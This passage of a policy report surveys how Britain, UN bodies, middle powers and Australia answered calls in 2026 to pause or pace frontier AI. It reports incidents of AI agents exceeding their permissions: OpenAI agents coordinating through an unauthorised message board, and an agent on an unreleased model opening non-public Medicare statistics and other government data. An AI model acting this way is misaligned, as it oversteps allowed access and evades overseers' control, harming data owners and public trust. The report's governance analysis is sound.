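The dispute over a shutdown power arose from the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for services such as health, energy and water and extends them to data centres. *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a new clause the Labour MP proposed in May 2026, would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems it uses, in an emergency.

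Under the scheme described in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, data centres would install shut-off equipment and practise using it. Ministers would give an operator as much notice of a shutdown as possible, and the operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. The operator would have to reduce the risk and set up monitoring before restarting. Eleven MPs supported the plan, but the government did not.

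Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords on 1 September. He said the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, he calls such a power a "vital safety net" that could halt a runaway system before it compromised critical infrastructure.

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September, the day before Amodei published his essay on pacing. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). The spokesperson added that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. The government instead offered the institute's research and the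 bill's existing rules on cyber security. Officials were also considering "targeted interventions" for the most serious risks.

The table compares Sobel's and Clement-Jones's idea of a shutdown power with a pause on training more capable models. The two measures would deal with different events.

| Event | Emergency shutdown power | Pause in Britain only | Worldwide pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model in a British data centre attacks a hospital | Ministers could switch it off | No effect, since the model already exists | No effect |
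| A model in an American data centre attacks a British hospital | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A company trains a more capable model in Britain | Ministers could stop it only by declaring an emergency | Training stops | Training stops |
| A company trains a more capable model in California | No effect | No effect | Training stops |

The Cabinet Office's main argument is strong against a pause in Britain alone but much weaker against the power Clement-Jones wanted, because switching off a model that is attacking a British hospital from a British data centre would help the hospital whatever happened abroad. According to Computer Weekly, Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group Control AI, which backed Sobel's amendment, wrote on X that ministers could also use the power if someone were developing superintelligence in Britain. That use would bring the power closer to a conditional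 halt, but only for development in Britain.

The government had also accepted the case for switching off technology within Britain. In August it proposed its own amendments to the bill, which would let ministers order essential services to remove or disable technology that threatens national security (Howse, 2026, *UK essential-services providers face tech supplier curbs under cyber bill tweaks*). Such an order would not stop people elsewhere from making or misusing the technology either.

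Other objections to the shutdown power are better. According to the news site Arab48, critics noted that some AI-driven attacks were discovered only after months, when they were largely over. Many of the data centres that run advanced models are in the United States. A shutdown could also cut off other customers of the same data centre, such as hospitals that keep their records there. Arab48 reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said having an off switch is better than not having one. But he thought British politicians should focus on persuading Washington to adopt rules that would meaningfully slow AI development.

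### A clause on AI incidents

In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He argued that no country can isolate itself from capable models that anyone can download. He also told developers, "if you can't adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The companies had already agreed in Seoul not to develop or release such a system.

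Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, said that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", ITPro reported. The government partly answered her a week later, on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

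Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. She worries that American developers will respond by keeping their best models out of Britain, which depends on them. She cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States.

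In the opinion piece *Cyber security*, Miller, an executive at an AI monitoring company, thinks the clause does too little. The clause lets the government gather information after an incident in which people lose "oversight or control" of an AI agent, but reporting a near miss would remain voluntary. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Smith reads the clause as providing for inspection and testing, but neither writer describes a power to stop a training run.

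### Burnham's warning

Burnham had paid little attention to AI before he took office in July, according to commentators quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to him on 29 November, days after a cyberattack, apparently carried out with AI tools, disrupted the work and pensions ministry. Its scientists said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they believed AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it, though they were highly uncertain.

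One response to that advice would be to hold off building substantially more capable systems until better techniques exist. Burnham chose a different one. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, and called for an international agreement on four "guardrails". According to Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), these are:

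- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong "and step in".
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can trust that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first guardrail could justify a halt if AI systems began to build their successors without human direction, because "step in" might mean stopping the work. But Burnham didn't define when anyone should intervene or who would have the authority, and eleven weeks earlier his government had rejected a domestic power to intervene.

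The clearest sign of a British response to Amodei's appeal is a telephone call on 28 November, in which Burnham asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Two days later Burnham announced the guardrails. The third resembles Amodei's request for outside evaluators, but none meets his request to limit the rate of progress.

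Britain is therefore graded "declines" on pacing. It gets the same grade on a pause, because ministers have answered warnings about extinction with testing and preparation. It "backs in part" a conditional halt, since it sponsored the Seoul commitments and has asked companies not to release systems they can't control. It also "backs in part" outside evaluation, which it funds but does not require. It is "silent" on compute caps.

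Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign his guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts their summit in November 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the text. Eleven days before Burnham's announcement, Trump told the APEC summit that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI. According to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026), Burnham has accepted that the existing approach may not always be sufficient. He has also accepted that the world can't wait until the summit to act. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before his nearest deadline, the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026.

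## United Nations officials and bodies

When UN officials such as the Secretary-General call for a stop to some use of AI, they speak for their offices, while expert panels report their own conclusions. Only resolutions and treaties adopted by member states record what governments have agreed to. Senior UN officials have called for a moratorium on some AI systems and a ban on one kind of weapon. None of the calls described here is for developers to stop training larger models, and none of the adopted texts limits how capable a model may become.

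### What officials have asked governments to stop

Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium in September 2021, eighteen months before the pause letter. She wanted governments to halt the sale and use of AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards were in place. Under her proposal, companies could have continued to develop these systems. She also called for a ban on AI applications that can't comply with human rights law. Facial recognition in public places was one of her office's main concerns.

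Her successor, Volker Türk, applied the same test in July 2023, when he said that governments must ban or suspend AI technologies that can't operate in compliance with human rights law until adequate safeguards exist. The test doesn't depend on training compute, so even a small program would fail it if it sorted welfare claimants by ethnicity.

Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the extinction warning in June 2023, telling reporters that the alarm was loudest among the people who had designed the technology and that the world must take them seriously. He favoured creating an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them, but he said only member states could create it.

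The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept the IAEA's inspections only on terms they choose. An AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly would inspect countries far behind the frontier and leave the United States and China largely alone. Such an agency could still help enforce a pause, because its staff would know how to count chips and check a data centre's records, but governments would first have to agree on a limit.

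Guterres has asked governments for an outright ban only on lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control and can't be used within the laws of war. In July 2023 he called for a treaty by 2026 to ban them. He renewed the call in September 2025, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The ban would cover a drone that chose its own human targets, but not the computers used to train its software.

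Guterres came closer to restricting development in December 2024, when he told the Security Council that no country should "design, develop, deploy or use" military AI that violates humanitarian or human rights law, according to UN Geneva (2024). His statement covers development, but only of military applications that break existing law.

In September 2026 he named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). His specific demand that month was again about weapons. "Killer robots must have no place in our future," he said, according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*.

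### What the weapons talks suggest about a pause

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under a convention on inhumane weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks. Russia voted against. In September 2026 Guterres was still asking for a ban.

A training cap would probably meet more resistance than limits on autonomous weapons, since it would restrict some of the world's most valuable companies as well as armies. But it might be easier to verify, because a run of 10²⁶ operations needs a large data centre, while an inspector can't tell from the outside whether a drone's software makes it autonomous or remotely controlled.

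States have occasionally banned a weapon before armies came to rely on it, as they did in 1995 with lasers designed to blind people. But few generals thought they needed those lasers, whereas the American and Chinese governments both regard advanced AI as essential.

### The advisory body and the scientific panel

In 2023 Guterres appointed a 39-member advisory body, which included technology executives, officials and academics, to serve for one year, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. In September 2024 its final report recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a fund to help poorer countries with AI. The members considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. They thought governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and concentrated.

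The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Guterres announced in February 2026 that its 40 members had been confirmed, according to the Daily Tribune (2026), which compared the panel to the UN's climate science body. The Assembly had approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

The Assembly asked the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, and limited its work to non-military AI. So the panel can report that a model evaded its overseers, but it isn't supposed to tell governments to stop a training run.

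In September 2026 the panel published a brief on OpenAI's July incident. The brief described how the company's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The panel concluded that the incident offered no assurance that people could reliably control such agents, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Advocates of pacing can fairly cite this finding, but not as an endorsement of pacing by the panel.

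### Resolutions, the Digital Compact and the Geneva dialogue

The United States proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Kariuki credited the United States with it on Britain's behalf in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*. The resolution calls on member states to avoid or stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. This is close to Bachelet's test, and it is the nearest any of these texts comes to calling for a halt, but it concerns only the use of AI, excludes military systems and is not binding.

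In July 2024, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, proposed by China, which encourages countries to help poorer ones build their ability to develop and use AI. A state following it would support more AI development in more countries.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, agreeing to set up the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They also made commitments on internet access, data and online safety. The compact does not cap AI capability or compute, and it contains no agreement to slow AI development.

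The dialogue held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly intended it as a forum where governments, companies and researchers could exchange views, and gave it no power to make rules. Even so, the Trump administration had criticised it in advance. In February Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that such forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", the Daily Tribune reported.

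Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. These counts measure attention to AI, and a government can raise the subject while wanting faster development.

### The red-lines appeal

On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for that year's UN General Assembly, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations had signed it. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, and to create effective ways to enforce these limits. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without permission.

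A red line doesn't limit training by itself. A developer could train a model of any size as long as neither the model nor its users crossed a line. But a rule against self-copying could work as a conditional halt, because a developer would have to stop if its model copied itself to outside computers during training. However, as Xue Lan pointed out in Hong Kong, a company may not know in advance when its model will cross such a line.

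None of the official statements described here responds to the appeal by name. Two days after the appeal was launched, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, a position that would rule out the enforcement the signatories probably had in mind. Some governments have discussed individual items on the list, as the United States and China did with human control of nuclear weapons, but those talks did not aim at the single agreement the signatories wanted by the end of 2026.

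### Two meetings of the Security Council

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, less than four months after the pause letter. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China's representative compared uncontrolled AI to a "runaway horse" and that the American representative objected to the use of AI for censorship and repression. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place for the discussion. Neither the Chinese nor the American remark addressed the six-month pause, which the letter's signatories had wanted to be under way by then.

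France, which held the Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, called the 23 September meeting. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first on the safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of human control. France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks. A European diplomat told Reuters that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war, The Straits Times reported.

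The Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair. Altman told the Council that companies shouldn't build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also said companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

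Both executives were describing what companies would do. They reportedly asked governments for common standards for testing models and a way to report incidents, and Amodei reportedly also asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and a system for checking that states keep their commitments. Eleven days earlier he had called for limits on the rate of progress, but he doesn't appear to have asked the Council for them. The checking system would be the most useful of these measures for a later pause, because neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down without a way to verify that the other is doing the same.

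Bengio went further and called for licensing of frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing could lead to a halt if it covered training and not only release, because a regulator could refuse permission. Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, which he called "the product of choices", Yeni Şafak reported. The licensing proposal was his own, since the panel's mandate is not to prescribe policy.

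Delangue said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. His account complicates the case for tighter controls because badly designed safeguards can hamper a company under attack.

The table gives the positions of the five permanent members, as reported in Xinhua's Chinese account of the meeting, dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* and People Matters' *Tech leaders to UN*.

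| Member | What its representative said | Grade on slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks | Backs in part |
| United Kingdom | Companies can't be left to prevent disaster alone; the world needs common safety standards | Declines |
| China | Development and security are equally important, and AI shouldn't become a "rich people's game" | Declines |
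| Russia | People must keep control of AI, but each state should decide on the controls for itself | Silent |
| United States | Rapid progress is "not a reason to pause its further development" | Rejects |

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came closest to endorsing pacing. Taken literally, his principle would require developers to slow down whenever their safety work falls behind. He also urged states to write common rules within the UN, a change from 2023, when France wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct. But he is not reported to have proposed a test for when safety work has fallen behind, or a consequence if it has.

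Kratsios, speaking for the United States, gave the clearest official rejection of a pause, since he used the word. He argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", so the UN should help countries build their own expertise, The Indian Express reported. This is a better argument against detailed global rules, which might be wrong and hard to change, than against a pause. People who don't understand a technology have a reason to wait before making it more powerful.

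The meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's Polish report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

### Why the UN cannot impose a halt

The General Assembly can pass a resolution that the most powerful states oppose, but on matters like this it can only make recommendations. Even if it voted 192 to 1 for a worldwide pause, every state would remain free to continue training frontier AI, including those that voted in favour.

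Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can declare a situation a threat to peace and require every member state to act. It did so in 2004, when it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. In principle, it could order states to stop training runs above a given size. But such a resolution needs nine votes and no vote against it from a permanent member, so it would fail if the United States voted no, even if the other fourteen members supported it.

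The Security Council's permanent seats date from 1945, and a commentator for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued that AI develops faster than diplomats can reach consensus. The veto may not be the main obstacle, though, because a halt that the American or Chinese government opposed would be very hard to enforce even if neither had a veto. If both governments wanted a halt, a single Council resolution could extend their agreement to countries where developers might otherwise move.

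States could also write a treaty without the Council, but it would bind only those that joined. In 2017, 122 states adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A treaty against large training runs could likewise attract many states but none that have trained a frontier model.

### Guterres's successor

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and by the end of November the Security Council had not agreed on a successor. The Council recommends a candidate to the General Assembly, and any permanent member can block the choice.

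According to UA.News' *The UN Security Council Has Not Agreed on a Successor to Guterres* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian, three candidates led after the tenth informal vote on 30 November, and at least one permanent member opposed each of them:

- Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development agency, had 11 supporters. Two permanent members opposed her, presumably the United States and Russia.
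- Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had risen from seven supporters to eight, with one permanent member against her.
- Rafael Grossi of Argentina runs the IAEA, the agency that Guterres suggested as a model for AI.

The American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the UN might need an acting leader if the Council couldn't agree by the end of December. Bachelet, also a candidate, withdrew on 21 September, according to Republic World's *Process To Elect the 10th UN Secretary-General on* (2026).

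The published accounts of the race for Secretary-General don't report any candidate's view on slowing AI development. They describe votes, nominations and, in Malay Mail's *More than a secretary, less than a general* (2026), growing calls for a first woman in the post. The next Secretary-General will have no power to order a pause, but can bring any threat to international peace to the Security Council's attention under the UN Charter.

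## Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and other middle powers

On 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council discussed the subject, 22 political leaders published a joint statement on frontier AI in New York. Most represent middle powers, countries with diplomatic and economic weight that can't set terms for the United States or China. Canada, Australia, Singapore, Norway and the United Arab Emirates signed, while Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia did not. The signatories repeated the warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to manage its risks, but they asked for testing and common standards, not a slowdown.

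### The Finnish–Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, initiated the statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text and the first signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
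2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third request comes closest to a limit on development. For example, if the institution set a threshold at a model that can do a month of AI research without supervision, governments would meet when a company built one. They could agree to halt further work, but the signatories haven't promised to. The statement isn't binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

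Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency within the UN, according to DCNews's *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN's role, which was evidently a concession to Trump. Støre hoped the G7 and the G20 would take it up. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

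Ursula von der Leyen signed the call five days after she backed the industry's efforts to pace frontier AI development, so a leader can support both. Signing the call alone counts only as "declines" on pacing, because its signatories mention the warnings about speed but propose testing in response.

### Canada's proposed stability board

Canada, which von der Leyen named as a partner on model evaluation, has said more than most middle powers. In April 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised Anthropic for giving its Mythos model to cyber defenders before the public, calling this "the responsible path" (Global News, *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'*, 2026). He was endorsing a company's own decision about release, which did not affect how fast Anthropic trained its next model.

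Solomon answered the September appeals more cautiously. On 16 September he told a conference in Montreal that the growing appetite for AI regulation was a "good thing". Asked whether AI poses an existential risk, he said, "We take all the risks seriously", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026). He pointed to Canada's AI Safety Institute and announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop AI that is trustworthy by design. If LawZero succeeds, developers would have a safer method to switch to, but they could keep using current methods in the meantime.

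That week Prime Minister Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Solomon discussed it with other G7 ministers on 22 September. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, he said the new body would test models before release and that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation".

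The Financial Stability Board has no binding powers. Each year it lists the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide, and national regulators make those banks hold more capital. A technology board that worked this way could name the most dangerous AI models, but it would depend on the US government to act against American ones.

Canada also has its own AI developer, Cohere, to consider. Its head, Aidan Gomez, objected to Amodei's request for relief from antitrust law on the same panel as Solomon, and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of "trying to pull up the ladder behind them". In his reported replies, Solomon did not take up Amodei's request for a slower pace. He returned to safety on 10 November, when he said the government's "number one priority is Canadian safety", including children's safety and people's data, according to *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier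 of AI’* (Jäger, 2026).

### Singapore, Norway and the Emirates

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he had signed because AI's risks cross borders. His digital minister, Josephine Teo, said, "As AI capabilities advance, AI safety capabilities must advance alongside them", according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. Her statement resembles the French foreign minister's principle that capabilities must not outpace people's ability to control them. But if safety research fell a year behind, the French principle would require developers to wait, while hers would require safety researchers to work faster.

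Norway's Støre said the world needed better control of AI, the national broadcaster reported (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026, *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*). The Emirati foreign minister signed for the UAE, which is also paying for large data centres.

### The states that did not sign

Signing the call was voluntary, so a missing signature doesn't amount to a refusal. A search found no report that Japan, South Korea or Switzerland had joined later, but it didn't cover what their ministers may have said elsewhere about the 2026 appeals. Their own laws and policies give some idea of their priorities:

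- Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote AI research and use. It has no penalties for developers.
- South Korea has a compute threshold in law, and its president, Lee Jae-myung, wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers.
- Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to join the Council of Europe's AI convention and adapt existing Swiss law to it.

All three governments, along with Saudi Arabia, signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which recognised a potential for catastrophic harm.

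Russia, which could veto any halt proposed in the Security Council, took no reported position on the speed of AI development when the Council met in September.

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, has observer status at the UN. In a message for January 2024, Pope Francis asked states to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI. Such a treaty could limit training, but the pope did not propose a limit. A Vatican document of January 2025, *Antiqua et nova*, discussed researchers' fears that AI weapons might threaten humanity's survival.

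| State | Pause | Pacing | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Norway, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Silent | Declines | Silent |
| Australia | Declines | Declines | Silent |
| Russia | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Japan, South Korea, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, Holy See | No grade | No grade | No grade |

The signatories' grades are based on the call and on the ministers' statements from April to November 2026 described here. Russia's grades are based on its statement to the Security Council. The last row has no grades because a missing signature doesn't prove that a government has been silent.

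### The case for testing and access

The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. That leaves about 5% for all other countries, including Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia. If they all stopped training AI, about 95% of the capacity would still be available for training.

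At a private discussion in Ottawa in June, an adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen" because Canada doesn't have the chips, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.

On this view, a middle power does more good by testing models than by demanding a halt. A small country can build a testing institute that developers take seriously. CNA reported that OpenAI cited Singapore's institute in an article on safety standards. Testers can also find faults that the developer missed, and fixing them protects users everywhere.

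Middle powers also need access to the strongest models, partly to defend their own networks. In September, Britain's testers briefly lost access at Washington's request. Canada has signed AI agreements with Britain, the EU, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, according to Global News' *In his first year as AI minister, what has Evan Solomon accomplished*. Such partnerships are meant partly to avoid dependence on a single supplier. A government that campaigned to slow American companies might risk losing access.

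This explains well why these governments don't halt training at home, but not why they won't ask Washington and Beijing to slow down. Like the EU, they would give up little by supporting a slower pace. Some may fear an American reaction, and others may want the technology and the investment that comes with it. Australia had a stronger reason than most to ask for a slowdown.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

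In December 2025 the Australian government published a national AI plan that dropped the government's earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk systems. The plan relied instead on existing privacy, consumer and workplace laws and created an AI Safety Institute with A$30 million and no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In July 2026 Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), on the website of independent MP Kate Chaney.

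He didn't know that on 18 June an OpenAI agent gathering information on public health spending had already opened non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was running on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating. OpenAI says the agent reached no patients' health records.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August. Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September without mentioning it, and the company later said he hadn't known about it. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI reported it by email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

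Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and cited it in support of the Finnish–Norwegian call. He also told the UN General Assembly on 24 September, "We can't ignore AI or prevent it" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, 2026). This was the closest any of the five signatories discussed here came to answering the demand for a pause.

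On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that he apologised, confirmed that agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without the company's email. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, since reporting was at their discretion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* quoted Kwon as saying that society's representatives "need to make more decisions so we are not making all these decisions".

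On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review. It promised a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety and security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Ministers will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its model causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke compared an AI agent to a gun and said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

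If these rules had been in force in June, they would have had different effects:

- A reporting duty would have brought the news to Canberra soon after OpenAI found the breach in August. It would have made no difference in the weeks before that.
- A "failure to prevent" offence might have led OpenAI to restrict the agent to approved websites, if the company had feared prosecution.
- Independent checks that apply only before release would have come too late, because OpenAI was still evaluating the model in-house.
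- Safety rules for development could have covered the evaluation, provided that Australia could enforce them against a company in the United States.

ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which relays Reuters, reports that Australia's regulator will check safety measures during development as well as deployment. The OpenAI-linked breach therefore led the government to go beyond liability and disclosure and reverse its December 2025 decision not to impose mandatory rules.

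But it did not lead the government to limit development. The announced measures include no ceiling on capability or compute, no waiting period between models and no power to stop a training run. Ministers could still add such limits. They plan to publish national standards by the end of 2026 and introduce the AI bill in 2027, and they have not released the full review.

Marles argued that Australia can't run away from AI if it wants a say in how the technology develops, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news compilation edited partly with AI. The government also has a commercial motive, since it wants American companies to invest there. OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting for clearance on large data centres in Australia, where each would be the main buyer of computing power.

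Those data centres would give Australia unusual leverage, because it could let a company train a model there only if the company agreed to stop when the model failed a safety test. An Australian court could enforce this conditional halt. The government has already shown it is willing to deny the two companies something they want, by refusing them exemptions from copyright law for training their models. But the reported plans attach no safety condition to the data centres.

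### Joint pressure on Washington and Beijing

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think middle powers could together impose safety requirements on AI companies that none could impose alone. In a commentary that PYMNTS summarised, they propose that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, along with the EU, make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. A company that might withhold a model from Australia alone would lose far more by withholding it from the whole group.

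The arrangement would work like a conditional halt on sales, and governments could tighten it to cover how a company trains its models. It would be fragile, because if Japan and South Korea admitted a model that the others had barred, their companies would gain an advantage and the others would face more pressure to follow. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now instead, with prison terms or billion-euro fines, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

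Countries that control parts of the chip supply chain could use them to put pressure on AI development. Advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, on Japanese chemicals and on memory that comes mostly from South Korea. If the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments agreed to license these exports only for chipmakers whose customers accepted a shared limit on training, new chips would become scarce in both the United States and China. That would answer Beijing's complaint about unequal treatment.

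The pressure would build slowly, because American companies would keep the chips they already own. Washington could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts and Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence. The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 after American lobbying, and those restrictions affected China, not the United States.

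None of the official statements described here adopts the chip plan or a joint condition on market access. Australia's proposed regulator and the EU's AI Act set conditions separately. Carney reportedly agreed at the G7 summit in June that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, according to BetaKit. Norway, which co-authored the September call, joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Its trade minister presented this as a way to create value and strengthen security, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Japan and South Korea signed the similar San Francisco declaration in November. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a common safety agenda to the next global AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027.

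## India, Brazil, African states and other Global South governments

In their speeches in 2026, leaders from the Global South (a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean) asked for computing power, skills and a say in the rules. Hardly any asked the leading companies to pause frontier AI, but hardly any argued against a pause either. India came closest to saying whether it supported one, through unnamed officials.

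### India's answer

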